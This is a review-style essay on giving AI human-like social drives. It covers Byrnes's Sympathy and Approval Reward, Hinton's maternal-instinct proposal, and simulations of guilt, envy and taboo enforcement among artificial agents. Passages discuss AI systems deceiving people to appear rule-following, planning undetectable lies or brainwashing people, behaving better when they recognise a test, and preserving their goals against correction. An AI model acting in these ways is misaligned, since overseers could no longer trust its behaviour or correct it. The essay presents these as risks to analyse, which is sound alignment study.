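| I regard them as a friend | Sympathy Reward: I feel good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: I feel good when they are pleased with me and bad when they are not |
| I regard them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I feel good when they suffer and bad when they are happy | Provocation Reward: I enjoy annoying them, so I pick fights |

In simplified form, the reward on each occasion is *f* × *a* × *v*, where *v* is how good the other person seems to feel, and is negative if they seem to feel bad. The size of *a* reflects how important the person seems, which Byrnes thinks the brain tracks through bodily arousal. The sign of *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose a senior nurse looks upset (*v* = −2), and her opinion matters a lot to the junior nurse beside her (*a* = 3). His reward is −6 if he likes her (*f* = 1), and he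 wants to comfort her, but it is +6 if he regards her as an enemy (*f* = −1), and he enjoys seeing her upset.

Byrnes worked out what this circuit would have to do from general ideas about brains and learning algorithms, and argued that it would explain a great deal of ordinary behaviour. He has not found it in anyone's brain, but he thinks the neurons that represent friend and enemy are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

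A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier or admire a rival's courage, which seems odd if their brains have marked that person as an enemy. Byrnes could answer with his point about "frenemies", that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any reaction would then fit one view of the person or the other.

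### How approval turns into pride

Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, because it would want only to make people feel good and might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. In humans, he argues, Approval Reward counteracts this, because people also want to be someone their friends admire, and that usually includes respecting what others want.

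His explanation of pride depends on the fact that people can get a reward just by thinking. Someone who sees a large spider and then closes her eyes does not calm down, because her brain's alarm also responds to the thought that a spider is nearby. Byrnes believes that approval works in the same way:

1. A nurse is talking to a colleague she admires, who is visibly pleased with her honesty. The nurse gets a reward.
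2. Later, alone, she imagines how the colleague would react to something she is doing and gets a weaker reward. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.
3. Thinking about herself brings to mind how she looks from the outside. The thought "I am an honest person" therefore feels good.
4. She comes to want to be honest, and also to want to go on wanting it, even when nobody is watching.

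Pride is the pleasant feeling in the later steps, and shame appears to be its opposite. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. Pride and shame also lead people to follow norms, but mainly the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The mechanism doesn't favour good norms over bad or silly ones, so it can make people as proud of wearing baggy jeans as of being honest.

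Programmers could not get the same result by rewarding good behaviour whenever they saw it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button each time a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to develop a desire to be seen following rules, and to deceive people when that works better. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as their visible behaviour. Byrnes says AI agents trained by reward will lack anything like it unless programmers deliberately write it in, and that nobody yet knows how.

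### Would an AI without spite still blame anyone?

Byrnes thinks developers can and should leave out the two hostile drives. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that an easy way to do this is to keep the friend-or-enemy setting (the *f* in the formula) always positive. He is not worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because it would sympathise with the victims and could work out that stopping the bully would help them.

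His account of punishment, however, gives the hostile drives a larger part. At first he explained norm enforcement by Approval Reward: if my friends admire honesty, I can show them that I value it by criticising a liar. A reader objected that this works only if people already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values, so somebody must have started punishing for another reason. Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps:

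1. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will choose only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy, gets angry and wants to punish her.
2. Everyone learns from quarrels like this that people get angry about things they dislike. Carol can then get angry with Ella for lying, and so show Doris, whom she admires, how much she values honesty. Byrnes thinks Carol may work herself up into real anger, or may just do what an angry person would do.

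An AI without the hostile drives would not take the first step. If it lived among people, it could still take the second, because it could learn the established practice from them. It could also judge that someone was to blame, since Malle and colleagues argue that this takes little emotion. A ward robot built to Byrnes's design would therefore probably still blame the assistant who slapped the patient, and act on that judgement.

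The robot would be less inclined to blame the assistant when blame did no good. Suppose a report would cause him 4 units of distress. A robot that had only Sympathy Reward and cared equally about everyone would report him only if it expected the report to spare patients more than 4 units. A person angry with him would count his distress as a gain, and might report him even if he were retiring the next day. The robot's restraint is an advantage if retaliation is just a cruel waste. But if Robert Frank is right that anger deters people because they know it does not depend on a calculation, an assistant on his last shift would have little to fear from the robot. Approval Reward could restore some of that deterrence by making the robot proud of reporting every slap, provided the people it admired thought it should.

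A society mostly of such machines is a harder case. None of them would start punishing out of anger, so they would have to learn punishment from people or work it out from concern for victims. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that institutions stay stable largely because roughly 99% of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them. If that pride depends on a practice that began with anger, designers who leave out anger need to check that the practice survives without it.

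Leaving out spite would not rule out stigma either. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man whose friends like baggy jeans mocks a stranger in skinny jeans who has done him no harm, and feels proud because he imagines his friends approving. An AI that admired managers who looked down on agency workers could learn to do the same, and Approval Reward would make it feel good about it.

Byrnes doubts the omission for a different reason. People may understand one another's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine that lacked a major human emotion might misread the people who have it. He suggests that the machine may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or that programmers may find some substitute. A commenter on his proposal suspected that whatever processes make an agent treat some people as allies will also make it treat others as adversaries. The commenter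 also suspected that more capable systems will increasingly resist attempts to separate the two. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter offers evidence from a working system, but an experiment with simple agents could begin to test their ideas.

### Who counts

Byrnes discusses three ways the friendly drives themselves could go wrong, one of which is that the AI could care about the wrong beings. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people need.

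Humans make both mistakes. Byrnes thinks they have inborn detectors for other people that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch, and that experience and culture settle doubtful cases, such as flies and bees. But sympathy also gives people a reason to avoid feeling it, because other people's suffering is unpleasant to them. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail: people may not think about the sufferer, may not see them as a person, may see them as an enemy, may consider them unimportant, or may convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. Fixing the friend-or-enemy setting would prevent only one of these failures. A robot that saw no one as an enemy could still neglect a patient by attending to someone easier to cheer up.

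Byrnes gives looking at someone's deformities instead of their face as an example of not seeing them as a person. A machine could have a similar problem, because he proposes giving it detectors like the ones people are born with, using ordinary machine learning to recognise human faces and speech. A detector trained mostly on undamaged faces might respond weakly to a man with severe burns, and the robot would then feel less sympathy for him even though it felt no disgust. Developers could test for this before putting the robot on a ward, which nobody can do with a human nurse's inborn detectors.

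Byrnes proposes to address the larger problem by aiming the AI's sympathy at people in particular. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. Farm animals show how weak that protection is, since treating them better usually does require some sacrifice. A commenter suggested that sympathy could also fade gradually with physical or political distance. If it fell with the square of the distance, someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much, and if it fell with the fourth power, for one ten-thousandth. Such an AI might conscientiously defend one country at the expense of everyone else.

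### Honesty when nobody can catch you

The second worry is that approval may keep people decent only because others can find them out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist, who each speak for part of his own mind. The pessimist says that Byrnes is honest because he can always imagine someone catching him in a lie. An AI far more intelligent than humans could plan lies that nobody would ever detect, so imagining being caught would not restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

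The optimist replies that people also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character. They have no reason to manipulate a character who does not exist, so their pride must involve more than collecting admiration. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies the other person would not mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be the honest person he takes himself to be.

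These replies show that pride can survive without a real audience, but they do not show that the imagined audience will stay strict. One reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* described deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional type they chose themselves. The reader had been unhealthily selfless, and afterwards felt proud of doing selfish things. This is one person's report, but an AI able to change its own code might make such a replacement much more easily.

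The pessimist adds that people start behaving badly or erratically when they have unchecked power or no company, so pride may depend on occasional reminders from real people. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble, though his power was never absolute. His example is weak evidence of how a machine would behave with almost none of the limits he faced.

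Programmers could keep reminding the machine by labelling its actions good or bad. Byrnes thinks that if they never stop, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, however, the machine's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old lessons may lose their meaning. He dislikes both options but leans towards never stopping, because human societies already work that way.

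Byrnes's main remedy concerns where pride comes from. A man may become proud of knowing about wine because people he admires love it, or because he loves it himself and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes calls these routes "person-first" and "desire-first", and thinks the second is more promising for AI. A machine that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person's reaction depends directly on how the machine comes across. He would instead make the machine dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. He hopes it would then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same.

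Byrnes believes that something like this explains his own scruples about honesty. He knows that the plan looks convoluted, and he is unsure how the brain links enjoying a thing with taking pride in it. He concludes that some pride would survive an extreme difference in power, but only if developers set the machine up correctly.

### When a goal wears down a virtue

The third worry is that an AI's goal may gradually undermine its virtues. An AI that tries to maximise pleasure while respecting social norms might change those norms a little at a time, without breaking any, until people accepted the heroin drip. AI safety researchers call a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an agent forbidden one way of reaching its goal takes the most similar way still open.

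The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue answers that virtue need not be short-sighted. An AI that took pride in respecting people would notice that it was gradually manipulating them, and would object to its own conduct. The pessimist complains that this makes virtue a matter of consequences, when its supposed advantage was that it did not aim at them. Byrnes replies that people can care both about how they act now and about how they influence the world over time. He accepts that the two will sometimes conflict.

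Byrnes also argues that there should be a range of strengths at which Sympathy Reward does some good without overwhelming everything else. If it is extremely strong, the AI cares about nothing but pleasure, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. There may not be one, because the AI's behaviour could jump from one extreme to the other when the strength changes slightly. Humans are some evidence that a balance is possible, since they sympathise with unhappy people without forcing them into machines that produce pleasant experiences. But no human has had the power to do that to everybody, and the pessimist thinks that humanity may yet move in that direction.

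*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI does not need human-like virtues, and that its motivations may be quite unlike ours as long as they produce safe behaviour in every situation it actually meets where it could go rogue. A designer who accepted this would not need to reproduce pride or shame. But the essay concedes that its reply does not remove the worry about the nearest unblocked strategy, so alien motives would not avoid Byrnes's third problem just by being simpler to describe.

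Byrnes's version has three requirements. The machine must have concepts of human emotions that programmers can find and label, it must use those concepts when it notices or thinks about a person, and those thoughts must then trigger the rewards. He suggests letting the machine watch a great deal of YouTube, looking inside it for the concepts it has formed, and having people talk to it and praise its good answers. Programmers could also choose whom it admires. But nobody has a complete model of human emotions to help them label the concepts, and Byrnes has not published a working system. He says he expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail, and prefers it because the alternatives he can think of look worse.

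### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026, saying, according to BetaKit, that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves. He offers the mother and baby as a model of how a less intelligent being can control a more intelligent one. He also thinks that only such AI systems could protect people from rogue ones.

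In October 2026 Hinton argued for it again at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he said a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because her instinct pushes her to attend to it. He also considered an AI that could rewrite its own code. A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to get rid of her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton thinks developers should build AI to feel the same way about its concern for humans.

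The argument about code is plausible, but it applies equally to goals that have nothing to do with mothering. Byrnes likewise argues that an AI that wants to cure cancer will want to keep that goal, because without it the AI is less likely to find the cure. A machine that wanted to make as many paper clips as possible would protect its goal just as carefully. If the argument is right, a good instinct might last once developers had installed it, but they would also have trouble correcting one they had installed badly.

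Hinton has not said how to install it. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first. It would also be difficult to check that it had worked. Hinton warns that an AI may recognise a test and behave better during it, which he compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Byrnes thinks talk of making AI love humanity adds little for an engineer, because the mechanism behind that kind of love is not interestingly different from the ones behind Sympathy and Approval Reward. If Byrnes is right, Hinton's proposal has the same unsolved problems as Byrnes's own.

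Some critics dislike the relationship that Hinton describes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN at the time of the Las Vegas conference that he had framed the issue wrongly, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense, since it can get her out of bed at night but has no say in where the family lives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic and said he had long proposed something similar. But he wants AI systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include submission to humans as well as empathy. Hinton thinks submission will not last once the machines are much more intelligent than we are.

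Other critics reject Hinton's reasons for thinking that AI needs such an instinct. BetaKit cites Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, who argues that physical limits on computing may prevent superintelligence from arriving as people imagine it. In an interview that the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported in October 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong and that his estimates of extinction risk had no scientific basis. Huang's company profits from the growth of AI, though that does not make him wrong. Neither objection shows that a caring AI would be impossible to build or bad to have.

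The behaviour of actual parents tests the analogy more directly. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* says that evolution seems to have solved the problem of making one being serve another's interests in the special case of parents and children, but that many parents still neglect or abuse their children. Maternal care is also selective in many mammals. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and usually butts other lambs away. A designer who copied the instinct faithfully would copy this selectivity too, and would have to find a way to make the machine treat eight billion strangers as its own young.

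### Mammalian values

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who argued that all mammals share seven emotional systems: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief of separation. Part of his evidence was that electrically stimulating certain areas deep in the brain produces similar emotional behaviour in different species. Sarma and Hay suggest that human values combine these mammalian values with human powers of thought and thousands of years of social and cultural development.

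Sarma and Hay offer this mainly as a way for AI researchers to describe human values, which a machine could use without having the emotions itself. A care robot that knew how strongly mammals react to separation could more easily understand why a confused patient keeps asking for her daughter. It would not need to feel that distress itself. Similarly, Byrnes would have to leave rage out of a machine's drives, but Sarma and Hay can include it in the machine's model of people.

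A description of this kind gives the robot no reason to help, since a torturer could use it as well as a nurse could. It also depends on disputed neuroscience. Some researchers doubt that emotions correspond to separate inherited systems as neatly as Panksepp believed. Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron later called for a systematic effort to replicate the main findings about human values before anyone relied on them to design AI.

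### Robots that have something to lose

Other researchers think that a robot will care about harm to others only if things can go well or badly for the robot itself. Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, list seven competences that a moral robot would need:

1. It has values that come from its own body. A care robot might need to stay charged and avoid damage.
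2. It develops moral principles by dealing with its surroundings and with other agents.
3. Its moral emotions work much like its other emotions, so that guilt about a wrong dose would guide its choices in the way that fear of a staircase does.
4. It can learn moral emotions by watching others.
5. It understands causation and responsibility.
6. It can learn what its actions lead to.
7. It can understand other agents' goals.

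Balkenius and colleagues argue that these competences would lay the foundation for robots that feel guilt, shame and pride, have compassion, and know how to assign blame. The fifth and seventh competences correspond to steps in the path model of blame. The paper is an outline, and its description of what the parts should do goes well beyond what anyone has shown them doing together.

In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues make a narrower argument about empathy. They object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising people's emotions and displaying suitable reactions, and has neglected feeling. A robot with only these abilities, they argue, might behave like a sociopath. They want artificial agents to be vulnerable and to have to maintain their own condition, so that another's distress can affect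 them through the same processes as a threat to themselves.

A robot of this kind, if it worked, would partly answer Carissa Véliz's complaint that a machine that has never felt pain cannot understand a request to get off someone's foot. But a low battery is not much like a broken hip, and even less like humiliation. Someone would have to explain how a robot whose troubles are heat, damage and lack of charge could understand a patient who hates having a stranger wash her. If the vulnerability involved real feeling, the robot could also suffer, which Thomas Metzinger wants to prevent. Without real feeling, the vulnerability would be a set of internal signals, and Véliz would ask again whether the robot cared about anything.

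### What each proposal would copy

| Proposal | Keep | Change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Sympathy and the wish for approval | Whose approval matters, who counts as a person, and what the machine takes pride in | Spite and provocation, if the machine can do without them |
| Hinton | A mother's concern for her baby | The object of the concern, which becomes all humans | Putting itself first, and the role of obedient assistant |
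| Sarma and Hay | All of Panksepp's emotional systems, as a description of people | Add human thought and culture to the description | Nothing from the description, though the machine need not have the emotions itself |
| Balkenius and colleagues | Guilt, shame, pride, compassion and blame | The needs behind them, which become those of a robot's body | Morality that rests only on rules from outside |
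| Christov-Moore and colleagues | Empathy that involves feeling | The vulnerable body, which becomes an artificial one | Empathy that only recognises and displays emotion |

The proposals differ most over how much a machine should care about itself. Hinton wants it to care more about us, while Balkenius, Christov-Moore and their colleagues want its concern for others to begin with concern for itself. But concern for itself could make a machine avoid the people it is meant to care for. A robot that cannot fall ill has little reason to keep away from an infectious patient. If designers make it fear corrosion, and a patient's vomit can damage its joints, it has a reason to avoid him that has nothing to do with his welfare. It might also learn to avoid other patients who look sick, as people do. Its designers could make the fear weak enough for care to win, but they would then have to decide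 how strong each drive should be, the same unsolved problem Byrnes faces with sympathy.

The two proposals also differ over where the robot should learn whom to blame. Byrnes would let programmers choose the people whose approval it seeks. Balkenius and colleagues would have it learn largely from its own dealings with others and from watching them. If the staff on a ward dismissed the slap, the robot Balkenius and colleagues propose might learn to dismiss it too. Byrnes's robot would do better only if its programmers had chosen people who took the slap seriously.

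## Simulations of guilt, envy and punishment among artificial agents

Nobody has built a machine with Byrnes's social drives, but researchers have given much simpler drives to simulated agents to see whether the agents then cooperate. They can add guilt to some agents, leave it out of others and run the same game thousands of times, which nobody can do with people. Experiments from 2017 to 2023 used agents that followed fixed strategies or learned only from reward. Since 2025, researchers have put language models into similar games, and punishment has worked much less well in these games.

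### Guilt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma for two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In a simple version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A player therefore earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the partner does. In the repeated game, the same two players play several rounds, so a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later.

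Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), modelled guilt in this game as a counter and a threshold. The counter goes up by one whenever the agent does something it classes as wrong. When the counter reaches the threshold, the agent has to give up some of its payoff to bring it down again, and may also change its behaviour. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, kept only the two extreme thresholds, so an agent either feels guilty after its first defection or never does. The lost payoff could represent an apology or self-punishment. They assume self-punishment, so the injured partner gets nothing from it.

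Their simulations contain six kinds of agent. Two have no guilt, and either always cooperate or always defect. Two have unconditional guilt, meaning they feel guilty after defecting against any partner. One of these cooperates from the second round on, while the other keeps defecting and loses some of its payoff to guilt every round. The last two behave like the unconditional pair but feel guilty only if their partner is guilt-prone too, and the effort of checking this reduces their payoff by a small extra amount.

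A ten-round game shows why the condition matters. Its payoffs follow the rules that Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han set out in a short version of the paper, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt in Structured Populations* (2023). In this example, guilt subtracts 2 points and checking subtracts 0.1.

An agent with unconditional guilt plays ten rounds against a defector that has none. Both defect in the first round and score 0, but the guilty agent loses 2 points from guilt. It then cooperates for nine rounds, losing 1 point each time while the defector gains 2, and finishes with −11 points to the defector's 18. An agent with conditional guilt finds no guilt in the defector, so it feels none itself and keeps defecting. Over the ten rounds it loses only 1 point, for checking whether the defector feels guilt, and the defector scores 0.

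When two unconditionally guilty agents meet, each loses 2 in the first round and gains 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 7. Two conditionally guilty agents get the same payoffs, except that each also loses 0.1 for checking in the round in which they defect.

| Score after ten rounds | Against a defector without guilt | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional guilt, then cooperation | −11 | 7 |
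| Conditional guilt, then cooperation | −1 | 6.9 |
| Defection without guilt | 0 | 0 |

Suppose half the agents in a population are defectors and everyone meets both kinds equally often. If the other half have unconditional guilt, their average payoff is −2 and the defectors' is 9. If the other half have conditional guilt, their average payoff is 2.95 and the defectors' is 0.

In the simulation, successful strategies spread because agents copy them. An agent compares its score with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how many more points per round the other earned on average. A lead of 1 point per round gives a 73% chance of being copied, and a tie gives 50%. The conditionally guilty agents lead by 2.95 points over ten rounds, or 0.295 per round, which gives about 57%. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, so no strategy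 disappears for good.

Conditional guilt can therefore replace defection, but it doesn't last. Once the defectors are gone, checking has no benefit, and agents that skip it score about 7.0, while those that check score 6.9. Unconditional guilt slowly takes over. Then a defector appears and takes 18 points from every agent it meets. Defectors multiply until conditional guilt becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

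The size of the guilt penalty also matters. If guilt takes away only 0.5 points, an agent can feel guilty in every round, keep defecting against a reformed partner and still finish with 13 points. With a penalty of 2, the same agent finishes with −2. Cimpeanu and colleagues show that guilt can beat all the defecting strategies only if it takes away at least as many points as cooperating does. But if the penalty is very large, agents that cooperate from the start displace the guilt-prone ones because they never lose points to guilt, and defectors then exploit these cooperators.

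### Guilt among neighbours

When every agent can meet every other, only conditional guilt spreads. Cimpeanu and colleagues then restricted who could meet whom, using two kinds of network. On a square lattice, each agent plays with its four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most agents have few connections and a small number have very many, as in many real social networks. The researchers ran each simulation for a million steps and averaged the results over the last hundred thousand. The cost of cooperating was 1 throughout.

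| Who meets whom | Conditional guilt | Unconditional guilt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone (100 agents) | Spreads only if checking is cheap, and does best when guilt costs about 1 | Does not evolve | Highest when guilt costs about 1, and higher when cooperating gives the partner 4 points than when it gives 2 |
| Square lattice (900 agents) | Dominates for guilt costs from about 1 to 8, if the partner gains 2 and checking costs 0.1 or less | Survives in some runs at intermediate guilt costs | Much higher, over a wider range of costs |
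| Scale-free network (1,000 agents, four connections on average) | Similar to the lattice when the partner gains 2 | Becomes common when the partner gains 4 | Higher than on the lattice when the partner gains 4 |

Unconditional guilt survives in networks because guilty agents form clusters. An agent in the middle of a cluster meets only other guilty agents. With the numbers from the ten-round game, it would earn 28 points from its four neighbours, while a defector with one neighbour in the cluster would earn 18. On the lattice, much of the extra cooperation comes from agents without guilt. When cooperating gives the partner 4 points, unemotional cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs, because clusters protect them as well.

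*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) is a journal version of this work with the same overall pattern. Agents in the model still know only whether to cooperate, and those with conditional guilt give up points to check whether a partner is guilt-prone, a check that is always accurate. An agent that pretended to feel guilty, gave up no points and went on defecting would earn 18 points from a conditionally guilty partner and leave that partner with −11.1. The model includes no such agent, which is a serious omission if Frank is right that moral emotions work as commitments only when they are hard to fake.

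Conditional guilt would also be a bad rule for the ward robot. A confused patient may hit the robot and feel no remorse, but the robot should still care about having given him the wrong dose. In the simulation, where the rule wins, withholding guilt from those who feel none protects an agent from exploitation by its equals. The patient is not the robot's equal and can't exploit it, so the robot doesn't need this protection.

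### Guilt and envy as rewards

The agents in these models do not learn anything from their own experience. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied agents that do, and gave them a reward function with a term for guilt and a term for envy. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, took it from a model of human fairness that Fehr and another economist, Klaus Schmidt, had published in 1999. For agent *i* in a group of *N*, the reward is

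*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is what the agent earns, and the sums run over all the other agents *j*. The first sum, the envy term, adds up how far others are ahead of the agent, and α sets its weight. The second, the guilt term, adds up how far the agent is ahead of others, and β sets its weight.

If two agents earn 10 and 4, and the weights on guilt and envy are both 0.5, the gap is 6. The agent in front gets 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7, losing 3 to guilt. The agent behind gets 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, losing 3 to envy.

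Each agent can raise its reward by narrowing the gap, but guilt and envy encourage different ways of doing so. Suppose the agent in front can give up 1 point to earn the other one 3. They would then have 9 and 7 points instead of 10 and 4, and the front agent's reward would rise from 7 to 8. Suppose instead that the agent behind can give up 1 point to destroy 6 of the other's. They would then have 4 and 3, and the reward of the agent behind would rise from 1 to 2.5, even though their combined points would fall from 14 to 7.

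Hughes and colleagues tested both terms in two simple video games, each with five agents that collect apples worth 1 point. Because agents collect apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals of their points, in which older points count for less. Any agent can fine another; the agent that imposes the fine loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from the water supply. The water is some distance from the field, and an agent that goes there to clean earns less than one that stays in the field. In Harvest, agents can take too many apples. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. At each step, an empty spot with three or more apples around it has a 5% chance of growing an apple, whereas a spot with only one nearby has a 0.5% chance.

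| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | Fail to cooperate | Fail to cooperate |
| Agents with guilt | Cooperate well, with two of the five regularly cleaning | Do slightly better |
| Agents with envy | No improvement | Do much better, even if only one of the five has envy |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead was to clean up waste, which made apples for the others. Fining did not help there, since a fine for staying in the field does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the agents needed to hold back, and they learned to do so because they were fined just as they took too much. Guilt was a poor guide in Harvest because who was ahead depended on where the apples happened to be at that moment.

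Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefits disappeared. This is some of the best evidence in the study about what an emotion might do for an artificial agent. In these games, the harm from greed comes much later than the reward, so an agent learning by trial and error has trouble connecting them. With an immediate penalty, it doesn't have to work out the connection. Human guilt may help in a similar way when someone feels bad about taking too many clean towels long before the ward runs out.

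Both emotions had drawbacks. Envy saved the apples in Harvest, but the agents lost huge amounts to fines, just as players in the human experiments lost money by punishing. Guilt wasted nothing but worked only if most of the group had it, because agents without guilt could exploit those with it. Unconditional guilt has the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, so that game's simplicity is not the only cause.

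A more basic problem is that neither term responds to wrongdoing. In people, guilt and blame depend on what someone did and why, but the formula's result depends only on who has more. In another of the team's tests, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one happened to start with twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that removed any apples the richer one had not yet collected. It gained nothing by doing so, and an ordinary learning agent never pressed the button. Agents with envy did, even though the richer agent had done nothing wrong. Agents with guilt gave away apples they had received by luck, even when this left them with fewer.

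The button test also shows the risk of relying on a drive for its useful effect without checking what else it does. The envy that protected the apples in Harvest made agents destroy someone else's apples in this test. It resembles the spite that Byrnes wants to leave out, and it helped the group only where the agents who had the most had also taken too much.

### Punishing agents that carry a mark

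In Harvest an agent has to discover whom to fine, whereas human communities often tell their members whom to punish. In medieval Iceland, citizens' juries could declare a man an outlaw, after which everyone had a duty to shun him and anyone could take his property. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) mentions this case and describes a simulation with a similar arrangement. Of the studies of learning agents covered here, this one comes closest to simulating stigma.

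Eight agents look for berries in a two-dimensional world that has plenty for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. They taste as good as the others, but 100 time steps after eating one, an agent gets less from every berry it eats. The agents see only coloured pixels and do not know at the start what a berry or a rule is. Each can punish a nearby agent with a beam.

Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no rules, one where eating a poisonous berry is taboo, and one where eating harmless berries of one other colour is also taboo. They call this additional taboo a "silly rule". An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour to the other agents but cannot see the change. The researchers decide which berries are taboo, and the agents have to learn everything else.

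| What an agent does | Its own points | The other agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | 0 |
| Eats a berry after the poison has taken effect | +1 | 0 |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

An agent that punishes a marked agent gains points, but the two together lose 20 points overall. So the taboos can benefit the group only if they change what agents eat.

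As a group, agents earned more reward when the poisonous berry was taboo than when there were no rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They earned even more when the harmless berry was also taboo, and they learned to enforce and obey the rules sooner.

The taboo on poison helps for the same reason as immediate guilt in Cleanup. The poison takes 3 points off each berry an agent eats afterwards, so the agent must eat twelve more berries before it has lost more to the poison than it would to a single punishment. By then it has eaten many things and can't easily tell which one poisoned it. A 35-point punishment soon after eating the pink berry is much easier to learn from.

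The silly rule helps by giving agents more practice at punishing. To earn 15 points, an agent has to notice a neighbour of the wrong colour, get within range and aim. These skills are the same whichever berry the neighbour ate, so a second taboo, which produces more marked agents, gives everyone more chances to learn them. An agent has to learn to obey separately for each colour of berry, however, and can do so only once others punish reliably. In the simulation, agents therefore learn to punish before they learn to obey, and extra practice at punishing makes them quicker to give up the poisonous berries.

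Köster and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why human societies have so many rules about clothes, hair and food that make no material difference. They also mention that such rules may show who belongs to a group, or that people may keep them because nobody knows which inherited rules matter. The simulation shows that their mechanism can work, but not that it is why any actual society forbids men to wear skirts. All three explanations could be true.

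The marked agents meet some of Link and Phelan's criteria for stigma, since other agents can see their label and they are worse off for it. But the label carries no stereotype, the agents aren't divided into "us" and "them", and none has more power than the others, since an agent that punishes someone in one minute may be marked in the next. The others also don't avoid a marked agent, and even have a reason to seek it out, because it is worth 15 points to them. Nothing in the design corresponds to disgust.

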